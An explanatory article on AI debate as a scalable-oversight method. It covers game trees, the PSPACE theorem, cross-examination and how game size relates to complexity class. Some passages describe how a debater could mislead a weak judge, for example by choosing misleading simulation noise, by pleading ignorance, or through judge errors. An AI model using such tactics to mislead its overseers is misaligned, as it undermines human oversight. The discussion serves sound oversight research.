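# Game-tree depth and branching as a test of the PSPACE claim for AI debate

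## Debate, game trees and complexity classes

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer themselves. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a weaker judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts it among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly.

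Much of the interest in debate rests on a theorem that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick calculations can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. This class almost certainly contains problems far beyond what such a judge could solve alone. The reasoning comes from board games, where the number of possible games grows rapidly as a game gets longer or offers more moves, but any one finished game is short and easy to score. Larger games, with more turns or more choices at each turn, are therefore an obvious test of whether debate lets a weak judge settle very hard problems. Whether they show this effect depends on the theorem's assumptions.

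### The rules of debate

Two debaters see the same question and each states an answer, though their answers may match. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides who wins based on the question, answers and statements. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's win is the other's loss, and each debater is trained to maximise its chance of winning. These debates take place during training, and a trained system can afterwards answer without one.

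Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans his way. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate follows only the line of argument that both sides think will decide the question, so it leaves out most of what a full comparison would have to cover, such as Bali's beaches or the mildness of an Alaskan summer. Alice committed to Alaska at the start and cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, so she loses once Bali beats Alaska.

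The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Its inventors call this their central claim and regard it as empirical, so it may hold in some settings and fail in others. The theorem describes an idealised setting in which a false answer always loses.

### Game trees

A game tree shows every way a game can go. Its nodes are positions and its branches are moves. The depth, d, is the number of moves from the start to the end of a line of play, counting both players' moves. The branching factor, b, is the number of moves available at a position. A leaf is a position where play ends. In a debate, a position is everything said so far, a move is the next statement, and a leaf is a complete transcript, which the judge rules on.

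A game with b = 2 and d = 3 has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaves, because Alice moves, then Bob, then Alice again, each with two options. The judge marks a leaf 1 if Alice has won there and 0 if Bob has.

```
Alice moves                          root = 1
                                   /           \
Bob moves                  S = 1                   T = 0
                          /     \                 /     \
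Alice moves          U = 1       V = 1       W = 1       X = 0
                     /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
Judge marks         1     0     0     1     1     1     0     0
```

The judge supplies only the numbers in the bottom row. The others follow from a rule that Plaat (1996) gives in its standard form in *RESEARCH & RE-SEARCH*, a thesis on game-playing programs. A position takes the highest value among the positions one move later if the player who wants a high number is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is to move.

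The calculation runs from the bottom up. At U, Alice can choose between a 1 and a 0, so U is worth 1, and V is worth 1 for the same reason. W is worth 1 whatever she does, and X is worth 0 because both moves there lose. Bob chooses one level up. From S he can go only to U or V, both worth 1, so S is worth 1. From T he can go to X, so T is worth 0. Alice picks S at the root, so the whole game is worth 1, which means she wins with best play.

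The number at each position is its minimax value, the result when both sides play optimally. Optimal play always secures this value, however much computation that takes. Simple counting is no substitute for that computation. Alice can force a win by opening with S, while her opponent can force a win if she opens with T. Yet each opening leads to four leaves, two of which Alice wins, so a player who counted wins or tried random moves after each opening would rate the two equal.

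If Alice and Bob play the game once, optimally, Alice moves to S, Bob moves to U or V, and Alice moves to the winning leaf. The judge sees three moves and marks one of the eight leaves, and that mark matches the value of the root. Only the players consider the other seven leaves, when they work out their moves.

A uniform tree in which every position offers b moves and every line lasts d moves has b^d leaves, but the judge sees only one line of d moves. Plaat gives chess a branching factor of about 35 and describes a million evaluations a second as relatively fast for 1996. At that rate, a program needs a second and a half to evaluate every leaf four moves ahead and 26 days to evaluate every leaf eight moves ahead, while the line only doubles in length. Irving and colleagues explain that debates can be short because they are unbranched, so the judge reads a single path even if the reason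 for an answer is the entire tree.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the resources needed to solve them grow with n, the size of the question. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists use polynomial growth as a rough boundary for what is feasible. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential function 2^n is about 10^30.

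The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. To prove a theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with such an algorithm. P is therefore the class of problems their judge can decide without the debaters.

NP contains the problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But checking a proposed group takes at most 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. So a judge who could never find such a group can still confirm one if a single AI system supplies the names.

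The claim that no such group exists is harder to confirm, because there is no list to show. An opponent helps because, if Alice makes this claim, Bob can win by naming a group. If Bob is good enough to find any group that exists, his failure to name one confirms the claim. The judge's confidence in the answer then depends entirely on Bob's ability.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. Minimax can take a very long time but needs little memory. A program can search the tree one line at a time, storing only the current line and the best value found so far at each position on it, then reuse the same memory for the next line. With b = 2 and d = 100, it visits about 10^30 leaves but stores only about a hundred positions at once. Perfect play in a game of polynomial length, such as Go with a limit on the number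 of turns, is therefore a PSPACE problem. So is counting the primes below 2^n, because a program can test the numbers one at a time and keep only a running total.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a program can try each possible piece of evidence in turn and erase it before trying the next. Theorists believe the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Computational Complexity still listed P versus NP as an open problem in December 2026. A proof that P and NP differ would also prove that P and PSPACE differ, since PSPACE contains NP.

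Confidence in the belief is high but shifts with new results. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his own at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture about how slow any algorithm for certain NP problems must be, and raised it to 96 when the same companies proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. If P turned out to equal PSPACE, the theorem about debate would still be true, but debate would add nothing, because a polynomial-time judge could already solve every PSPACE problem without debaters.

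By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play, over polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The proof matches the debaters' alternating turns to a standard logical form of PSPACE problems. Irving and colleagues call the connection with machine learning an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They infer that the judge's weakness need not, in principle, be what limits the answers.

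### A finished game of Go

Suppose, for example, that a Go novice asks for the best move in some position, and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than people do, supplies one. The novice would have to be roughly as strong as AlphaZero to judge the move alone. But a second copy of the program can play the best countermove it finds, the first copy can reply, and the two can continue until the game ends. The novice then only has to check that both sides kept to the rules and count the score.

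A novice can easily see who won a game without knowing which moves were mistakes, even with the full record at hand. The score is useful because of the players' skill. When both players are perfect, the result of one game is the minimax value of the starting position. A game between two professionals gives weaker evidence, and Irving and colleagues say only that the winner is likely to be the better player. The PSPACE theorem assumes perfect players, but any debate that people can actually stage will be closer to the match between professionals.

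### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is proven, so no game of any size can refute it. Games can only provide evidence about whether real debates meet its conditions, which are optimal players, an exact judge and play that reaches the end.

The small tree above shows what happens when a player plays imperfectly. If Alice opens with T, the losing move, Bob should answer with X. If he plays W instead, Alice wins, and even a judge who scores the final position perfectly will draw the wrong conclusion about her opening. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) explicitly states the PSPACE result for "unbounded debaters", which have no limit on their computation. Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system is unbounded. They hope that debaters close to optimal would still try to be honest and would merely miss some arguments, but they admit that this hope is "far from a solid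 argument".

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. They doubt that even advanced AI systems will solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. If they are right, AI debaters won't be able to play optimally on the problems that make the theorem impressive.

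An exact judge marks every leaf correctly. In Go the rules determine the correct mark, but in a debate about a proof or a policy a person has to judge, and people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A single error can change the result of the debate. If the judge would wrongly mark the winning leaf below U as a 0, then U is worth 0, Bob moves there, and both S and the root drop to 0. A wrong mark on one of the leaves below W would change nothing, because Alice has another winning move there. The harm therefore depends on where the errors are as well as how many there are. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that there is some standard of judging above which only the debaters' own ability limits debate, and they leave open whether people meet it.

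The last condition is the easiest to overlook because board games usually end. Professional games of Go rarely pass 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed artificial ones longer than 10^47 moves. Debates need a length limit, which may stop play before the matter is settled. If play in the small tree stopped after two moves, the judge would face U, V, W or X with a move still to come, and would have to work out what Alice could do next. Chess programs have the same difficulty when they stop a search early and estimate who is ahead. Plaat notes that this estimate must summarise all the remaining play in one number, which is much harder than recognising a win when the game is over.

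Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater argue that the question cannot be settled within the debate's length limit. In a debate of 100 moves about who wins a long game, Alice could claim that the game will go on past move 100. She then plays to delay and Bob plays to win quickly, and if he wins by move 100, he has shown her claim to be false. The judge has to reward such claims with care, since debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won. People could notice a debater who pleads ignorance too often, but they may not notice when the debaters should have admitted that the question was out of reach and neither managed to show it.

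## How alternating moves let a polynomial-time judge decide PSPACE problems

The PSPACE theorem depends on how much more a weak judge can decide when a debate has more moves. The theorem assumes an idealised debate in which the question q has a yes-or-no answer, Alice argues for yes, and Bob argues for no. The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, H, which outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. The debaters have unlimited computation, but the length of each statement must be polynomial in n, the size of the question.

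### Adding one move at a time

With no moves, the judge computes H(q), so it can decide the problems in P. Irving and colleagues compare this with supervised learning, in which a system learns from answers that people can work out themselves.

With one move, Alice supplies a piece of evidence x and the judge computes H(q, x). The answer is yes if at least one x makes the output 1. Logicians write this as ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there exists", and NP is the class of problems with this form. For example, if the question is whether 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, x is a list of 300 such users. Irving and colleagues compare this case with reinforcement learning, in which people can reward an output they could not have produced.

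With two moves, Bob can reply to Alice's x with a y. Alice now needs an x that wins against every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all". Obiedkov (2025), in *Complexity Theory*, gives the example of deciding whether a logical formula is as short as it could be. Suppose Alice claims that "(a and b) or (a and not b)" has a shorter equivalent. She names the formula "a", and Bob wins if he can find values of a and b that make one formula true and the other false. He can't, because the formulas match in all four cases. With 100 variables there would be about 10^30 cases, far too many for the judge to check, but if Bob named one where the formulas differ, the judge could confirm it at once.

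Problems of this two-move form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes whose first level is NP. Each further move adds another "there exists" or "for all" and raises the level by one.

| Moves | Condition for the answer "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP, the first level |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Second level |
| 3 | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | Third level |
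| d, a fixed number | d alternating quantifiers | Level d |
| Polynomial in n | Polynomially many alternating quantifiers | PSPACE |

A debate limited to ten moves stays at the tenth level of the polynomial hierarchy, however large the question is. A debate can reach PSPACE only if the number of moves grows with the size of the question.

Every level contains the ones below it, but nobody has proved that the levels differ. Obiedkov notes that theorists do not know whether the two versions of a level, one where Alice moves first and one where Bob does, are the same class. If two neighbouring levels were equal, every higher level would equal them too, and adding a fixed number of moves beyond that point would not let the judge decide any more problems.

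### A formula decided in three moves

A logical formula is a convenient subject for a small debate. Its variables take the value 1 for true or 0 for false, Alice and Bob take turns to set them, and Alice wins if the finished formula is true. Goldberg (2022), in *Computational Complexity; slides 9, HT 2022 PSPACE-complete problems, alternating TMs*, calls this the Formula Game. Suppose that Alice defends this claim:

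```
there exists x1, for all x2, there exists x3:
(x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or not x3)
```

Alice sets x1, Bob sets x2 and Alice sets x3, so the tree has eight leaves.

| x1 (Alice) | x2 (Bob) | x3 (Alice) | False bracket | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | First | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | First | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Second | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None | 1 |
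| 1 | 0 | 1 | Third | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Second | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | None | 1 |

Alice should open with x1 = 1, which makes the first bracket true, and then set x3 to whatever value Bob chose for x2. If he sets x2 = 0, the second bracket is true and x3 = 0 makes the third true. If he sets x2 = 1, the third bracket is true and x3 = 1 makes the second true. The judge puts the three values into the formula and finds the formula true. It has checked one of the eight leaves, and its verdict matches the minimax value of the whole tree.

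If Alice opens with x1 = 0, Bob can win by replying with x2 = 0, which makes the first bracket false whatever she does next. If he replies with x2 = 1, she can still win with x3 = 1, so the judge relies on Bob to exploit her mistake.

Alice can force a win even though five of the eight leaves are losses for her, because she sees x2 before choosing x3. If she had to set both x1 and x3 before Bob moved, she would lose, even though the leaves and their marks would be the same. Bob would answer x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 with x2 = 0, and he would answer x1 = 1 and x3 = 0 with x2 = 1. If she chose x1 = 0, he would set x2 = 0 and make the first bracket false.

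### Why debate reaches PSPACE and no further

The mathematics behind the theorem is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied the alternating Turing machine, a theoretical computer whose computation can branch. At some branch points only one branch has to end in a yes, as when Alice picks a move, and at others every branch does, as when Bob picks. They proved that this machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory, and that a fixed limit on the number of alternations gives the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* traces the idea of unbounded debaters convincing a polynomial-time judge back to this work. Irving and colleagues could prove their theorem in two sentences because they started from a textbook result that every PSPACE problem has the form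 in the last row of the first table.

Debate can't decide problems outside PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can always work out who wins by searching the tree one line of play at a time. On the formula above, it might start with x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 and find that Alice loses with either value of x3. Bob can beat x1 = 0, so the program skips the rest of that half of the tree and tries x1 = 1. If x2 = 0, Alice wins with x3 = 0. If x2 = 1, she loses with x3 = 0 but wins with x3 = 1. The program has then checked five leaves, which is enough to show that Alice wins the game.

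A debate of d moves with L bits in each has up to 2^(dL) leaves, but a single line of play takes only dL bits to store. The program also needs memory to run H, which it can reuse at every leaf. The total memory is polynomial as long as d and L are. Chandra and colleagues save a little more by storing only the current position and a record of the choices that led to it, so the memory grows no faster than the depth of their machine's tree.

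It remains to show that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. A program that uses a polynomial amount of memory has at most 2^s possible states, where s is the number of bits needed to describe its complete state, including its place in the code. If it runs for more than 2^s steps, it must repeat a state and then loop forever, so any such program that answers yes does so within 2^s steps.

Alice claims that the program gets from its starting state to a particular "yes" state within 2^s steps, and she gives the program's state at the halfway point. Bob picks one half to dispute, Alice gives the state halfway through that half, and so on. After s rounds the disputed stretch is a single step, which the judge checks against the program's rules.

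If Alice's original claim is true, she can give the true halfway state each time, so Bob has no false half to pick. If her claim is false, at least one half must be false whatever halfway state she gives, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks the false half. The final claim, about a single step, is therefore true exactly when the original claim is, and the judge can check it. With s = 100, the program might run for 10^30 steps, but the debate takes 100 rounds and about 10,000 bits. The length grows with the square of s because Alice describes an s-bit state in each of s rounds.

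Irving and colleagues suggest using the same method to debate the outcome of a simulation, such as a long physics calculation. They warn that it works only if the simulation is deterministic. If every step includes random noise, Alice could choose noise that makes each step look plausible but leads to an extremely unlikely outcome. The theorem still holds if the question specifies all the random numbers in advance, but they doubt that practical AI systems could learn to debate this way, particularly if small changes have large effects.

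### Large trees and changes of turn

A large tree alone adds little to a debate's power. Suppose the debaters can use m bits between them, where m is polynomial in the size of the question, and can divide those bits in different ways.

| How the debate runs | Branching factor | Depth | Leaves | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes one m-bit move | 2^m | 1 | 2^m | NP |
| Alice makes m one-bit moves and Bob makes none | 2 | m | 2^m | NP |
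| Alice makes an m/2-bit move, then Bob does | 2^(m/2) | 2 | 2^m | Second level |
| Alice and Bob alternate for m one-bit moves | 2 | m | 2^m | PSPACE |

All four debates have the same number of leaves, about a million if m = 20. When Alice makes a single m-bit move, all of the tree's size comes from branching, and the judge can decide only problems in NP. When the players alternate one bit at a time, the judge can decide all of PSPACE. Depth doesn't explain the difference, because a debate in which Alice makes m one-bit moves in a row is just as deep but still reaches only NP. Her m moves are equivalent to a single m-bit move. Lecture notes from Boston University accordingly define the levels of the polynomial hierarchy by the number of times the turn passes from one player to the other, however many steps a player takes in between.

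Even changes of turn matter only if they affect the verdict. If Bob spoke after each of Alice's bits but the judge ignored him, the debate would have twice the depth and many more leaves, but it would still decide only problems in NP. Ignoring the opponent's moves in between can also let a player spell out a long statement one bit at a time, so a debate of polynomially many moves needs only two options per move to reach PSPACE.

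The tree must still be large, because a polynomial-time judge can check every leaf and compute the minimax value without help if the number of leaves is only polynomial in n. A debate of ten moves with two options each has 1,024 leaves for a question of any size, and a debate of log2 n such moves has n leaves. Both decide only problems in P, even though the players alternate throughout. The number of leaves is also a poor guide to difficulty in generalised board games, for related reasons.

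### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting the primes below 2^n. The best method they cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10^15 for n = 100. In a debate, Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range, and the judge finds her count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong. Bob says which one, Alice splits that range, and they continue until a single number is left.

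There are six primes below 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose that Alice says there are seven.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge tests that one number, finds that it is 3 × 5 and gives the win to Bob. Alice could have put her error elsewhere, for example by overstating the count for the lower half, but Bob would then have challenged that count instead. If she had said six at the start and given correct counts throughout, he would have had nothing to dispute.

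A debate over the number of primes below 2^100 needs 100 halvings of the range. The judge does some addition and subtraction and tests one number for primality, all in polynomial time. But Bob needs correct counts of his own to know which half's count is wrong, and computing them may take far longer than the debate.

### How wide choices keep a debate short

Halving can also shorten ordinary arguments that, as Irving and colleagues point out, may seem to need a long debate because each step builds on the one before. Alice can state the conclusion reached halfway and let Bob choose which half to examine. Repeating this for ten rounds narrows a 1,000-step argument to one disputed step.

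Some questions need even fewer moves because each move can range over many options. Suppose the judge can correctly rank any two holiday destinations. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so Alice has to name the best. Two moves are enough whether there are ten destinations or a million, since a longer list only increases the branching factor. The judge's rankings must be consistent, though. If it preferred Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii, Bob could beat any of the three. And when the judge can't compare two destinations correctly unaided, as in the dispute over the passport for Bali, the debaters need more moves.

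Irving and colleagues contrast this with amplification, a related method Christiano and others proposed the same year. In amplification, a person breaks a question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the combined answer, and it can break down the subquestions in the same way. If the person can compare only two destinations at a time, finding the best of 1,024 works like a knockout tournament with ten levels, and finding the best of a million takes 20 levels. The depth grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations, while the debate still takes two moves.

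Amplification is still as powerful as debate in the complexity-theory sense, because recursion of polynomial depth and debates of polynomial length both solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. In practice, they differ in who chooses the branch. A debater trains to find the one objection that matters among a great many, while in basic amplification a person, or a model that imitates one, has to think of the right subquestion. When there are too many plausible subquestions, the person may never ask the one that would expose a mistake. Irving and colleagues add that amplification would lose this disadvantage if developers trained the part that asks the questions to compete against the part that answers them.

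Some debates need depth even when each move has many options. Irving and colleagues expect a question about the average of a large data set to need at least logarithmic depth, because the natural debate divides the data into smaller and smaller groups, as in the prime-counting example. The debaters would also need to describe those groups in a way the judge could understand.

### How much of the debate the judge must read

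Even a single line of play can be too long for a person to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can take in only three at a time, and they note that the PSPACE result still holds in theory. *Debate is efficient with your time* introduces debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits, from the question and transcript together, that a judge must read to be sure of the correct verdict when the honest debater plays optimally.

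Goldberg's slides include an extended Formula Game that helps show why this number can be small. After the players have set all the variables, Bob picks a bracket and Alice picks a term in it that she says is true. If all three variables in the earlier example are 1, Bob might pick the third bracket, and Alice would pick x2. The judge has to look at only one variable. If the formula is false, Bob can pick a false bracket, and Alice will have no true term to pick.

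A similar procedure, called cross-examination, works for any polynomial-time judge. The debaters first write the judge's calculation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. After the original debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate, including the final verdict. If her verdict is wrong, at least one gate has an output that does not follow from its inputs, and Bob points to one such gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs. In a circuit with g gates, the pointer takes log2 g bits, so the judge reads log2 g + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates.

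The debaters could instead trace the circuit from its final gate back to a single input, with Alice choosing the path at some gates and Bob at others. That takes about as many moves as the circuit has layers. For a circuit with a trillion gates in a million layers, the judge would read about a million bits. With cross-examination, the judge reads about 43 bits, because Bob chooses once among all the gates instead of the debaters choosing between two inputs at each layer.

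The main theorem of *Debate is efficient with your time* is that O(log n) bits are enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. O(log n) means at most a constant multiple of log n for large n, so doubling the question's length adds at most a fixed number of bits to this limit. PSPACE/poly is slightly larger than PSPACE because the judge also receives a polynomial amount of information in advance, which can depend on the question's length but not on its content.

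If the answer can depend on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log2 n bits. A judge that reads k bits, choosing each location based on what it has already read, has fewer than 2^k locations it could ever look at. If k is too small, some part of the question can never affect its verdict. Letting the judge make random choices and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

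Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved that a judge who tosses O(log n) coins can decide any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. This does not contradict the claim above, because they count only the bits read from the debate, whereas debate query complexity also counts the bits read from the question.

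*Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is log2 of a million, the minimum for a problem whose answer depends on the whole question. The number of queries that cross-examination guarantees will be enough depends on the size of the judge's circuit, rising to 43 for n^2 gates and 63 for n^3. Those numbers are still very small, but they count only what the judge reads. They leave out the work of the debaters, since Alice has to write out every gate and Bob has to find the faulty one.

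The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation and that everyone knows the judge's circuit. Nobody has a circuit for a human judge's reasoning, so Alice could not write out its gates and Bob could not point to a bad one. The same work leaves open how to handle opaque judges, such as large language models, and debaters with limited computation. It also leaves open whether debates between real language models would need as little reading as the theory predicts.

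### Judges with exact rules

Irving and colleagues say that their complexity arguments "are analogies only", and the analogy leaves out the difficulty of human judgement. The theorem lets its user choose H to suit the problem. In the examples above, H evaluates a formula, checks one step of a program or tests one number for primality, and in each case an exact rule settles the last disputed point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, observe that human judgement is noisy and expensive by comparison. Irving and colleagues hope debate could answer questions such as "Should we interview Eve?", based on a CV and links to her past work. The debaters could narrow their disagreement to one sentence in her CV, but a person would still have to decide what that sentence implies about her.

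## Why the size of a game's tree does not fix its complexity class

A large tree adds little to a debate's power unless the debaters also alternate more times as the question grows. In board games too, a larger tree does not necessarily mean a harder problem. The table compares the estimated number of possible games with the complexity class of a generalised version, in which the board can have any size.

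| Game | Options per move (b) | Moves per game (d) | Possible games | Class of the generalised game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 9, then one fewer each move | 5 to 9 | 255,168 | PSPACE-complete, as five-in-a-row |
| Connect Four | 4 | 36 | 10^21 | In PSPACE, completeness unknown |
| Checkers | 2.8 | 70 | 10^31 | EXPTIME-complete |
| Othello | 10 | 58 | 10^58 | PSPACE-complete |
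| Hex, 11 by 11 | 96 | 50 | 10^98 | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess | 35 | 80 | 10^123 | EXPTIME-complete |
| Go | 250 | 150 | 10^360 | EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules |

The figures for Connect Four, checkers, Othello and chess come from *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994), a thesis on which games computers could solve. The tree sizes for Hex and Go come from *Games solved* (Hsu, 2013), a set of lecture slides. *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine and Hearn) surveys the proofs of the games' complexity classes. Connect Four is in PSPACE because every move fills a hole, so a game can't have more moves than the board has holes.

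A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and a polynomial-time program can translate every other PSPACE problem into it. EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, and its complete problems are defined the same way. EXPTIME contains all of PSPACE, because a program with s bits of memory that finishes does so within 2^s steps. Theorists believe that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE but have not proved it. They have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, so generalised chess and checkers, which are EXPTIME-complete, have no polynomial-time algorithm. Generalised Hex, which is PSPACE-complete, would have one if P equalled PSPACE.

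The tree sizes are rough estimates. Ten options per move for 58 moves gives 10^58 games of Othello, but *An estimation method for game complexity* (2019) samples random games and estimates about 6.5 × 10^54, roughly 1,500 times fewer. Errors in game length matter most because the length is the exponent. At 250 options per move, Go has about 10^360 games if they last 150 moves and about 10^506 if they last 211, another common estimate of their length.

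### Why a fixed board has no class

Standard chess has a fixed board size and a finite number of positions, close to 10^50 by Allis's estimate. In principle, a program could store the best move for every position and look it up. No computer could hold such a table, but a complexity class describes how the time or memory a problem requires grows with the size of the input, and in standard chess that size is fixed. As Demaine and Hearn note for 8 by 8 checkers, the best possible algorithm takes constant time.

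The question of who wins from the starting position is even simpler in this sense. One program could only print "White wins", a second "Black wins" and a third "draw". One of the three answers the question correctly and instantly, although nobody knows which.

A complexity class applies only to a family of games of increasing size, so someone has to decide how the game grows. If noughts and crosses keeps its three-in-a-row rule on a larger board, it becomes trivial. On any board of at least 5 by 5, the first player takes the centre and then a neighbouring square on a line the opponent has not touched. This pair has an empty square at each end, and the opponent can fill only one, so the first player wins on the next move. If the players need five in a row instead, deciding who wins from a given position is PSPACE-complete, as Reisch proved in 1980.

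Extending chess to larger boards takes more invention. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. In their version, each side has one king, and the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow with the board. Their proof does not need knights. The theorem is about this family of games, and standard 8 by 8 chess is at most one small member of it.

### Larger trees in easier classes

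By these estimates, 11 by 11 Hex has about 10^67 times as many possible games as standard checkers. Yet generalised checkers is EXPTIME-complete, while generalised Hex is in PSPACE. Othello also has a much larger tree than checkers, but its generalised version is in an easier class.

Ranking games by tree size gives a different order from ranking them by complexity class. The tree size of standard checkers reflects a typical game of 70 moves with few options at each move, because players must capture when they can. The complexity class depends on how long play can last as the board grows. In Hex, each move fills a cell, so a game on an n by n board ends within n² moves. In checkers, kings can move back and forth, and without a rule to stop this, a game can last exponentially many moves.

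Two games with the same length and number of options can differ in complexity class. In a version of Hex on a network, one player tries to connect two marked points and the other tries to stop them. If they take turns claiming points, the game is PSPACE-complete. Even and Tarjan proved this for general networks in 1976, and Reisch later did so for the ordinary Hex board. *Planar PArcK is PSPACE-complete* (2026) restates both results, the second for networks drawn without crossing lines. But if the players claim links between points instead, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide the winner. With 100 points or 100 links to claim, either game has up to 100! (about 10^158) orders of play.

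### Nim

Nim is easy to solve even though it can be played in many ways. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the game can be played in 431,128 ways, more than noughts and crosses. Yet a player can work out who wins with perfect play by writing the heap sizes in binary and checking whether every column has an even number of ones.

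| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The player to move can force a win if any column has an odd number of ones, as the twos column does here. Alice removes two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with an even number of ones in every column. If Bob takes the whole heap of 5, she reduces the 4 to 1, leaving two heaps of 1. Bob takes one and Alice takes the last counter.

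The rule works because each move changes only one heap, so if all the columns are even, any move makes at least one of them odd. The opponent can always make them all even again. Since the columns are even when the table is empty, the player who keeps restoring them takes the last counter.

Nim stays easy to solve even when the heaps are enormous. A heap of 10^30 counters takes only 100 binary digits to write down, but clearing it takes 10^30 moves if the players remove one counter at a time. That one heap can be played out in about 2^(10^30) ways, far more than any game in the first table, yet an algorithm can decide who wins with a quick pass over the digits. A polynomial-time judge who knows the rule therefore learns nothing from watching two experts play Nim, however many heaps they use.

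Sprague and Grundy independently showed in the 1930s that any finite game in which both players always have the same moves available is equivalent to a single Nim heap. But Demaine and Hearn point out that the obvious way to calculate the size of that heap may require examining exponentially many positions. Some of these games are PSPACE-complete, so the equivalence does not guarantee a quick way to work out who wins.

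### Positions that occur more than once

A game tree contains a separate copy of a position for every order of moves that leads to it. *Solving games*, by Heule and Rothkrantz, gives the example of a Connect Four position that three different openings reach after four moves. Such repeats are called transpositions, and programs store the results to avoid analysing the same position again. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 games but only 5,478 positions, and Othello has about 10^58 games but only 10^28 positions.

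Symmetry reduces the work further. In Qubic, a form of noughts and crosses played in a 4 by 4 by 4 cube, there are 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 sequences for the first three moves, but only seven need separate analysis after allowing for symmetry.

A proof of the best result may also need very few of the remaining positions. Heule and Rothkrantz compared each solved game's estimated size with the number of positions for which its first published solution had to store a move.

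| Game | Year of solution | Positions in the game | Possible games | Positions in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic | 1980 | 10^30 | 10^34 | 2,929 |
| Go-moku, a form of five-in-a-row | 1994 | 10^105 | 10^70 | 138,790 |
| Awari, a game of moving seeds between pits | 2003 | 10^12 | 10^32 | 889 billion |

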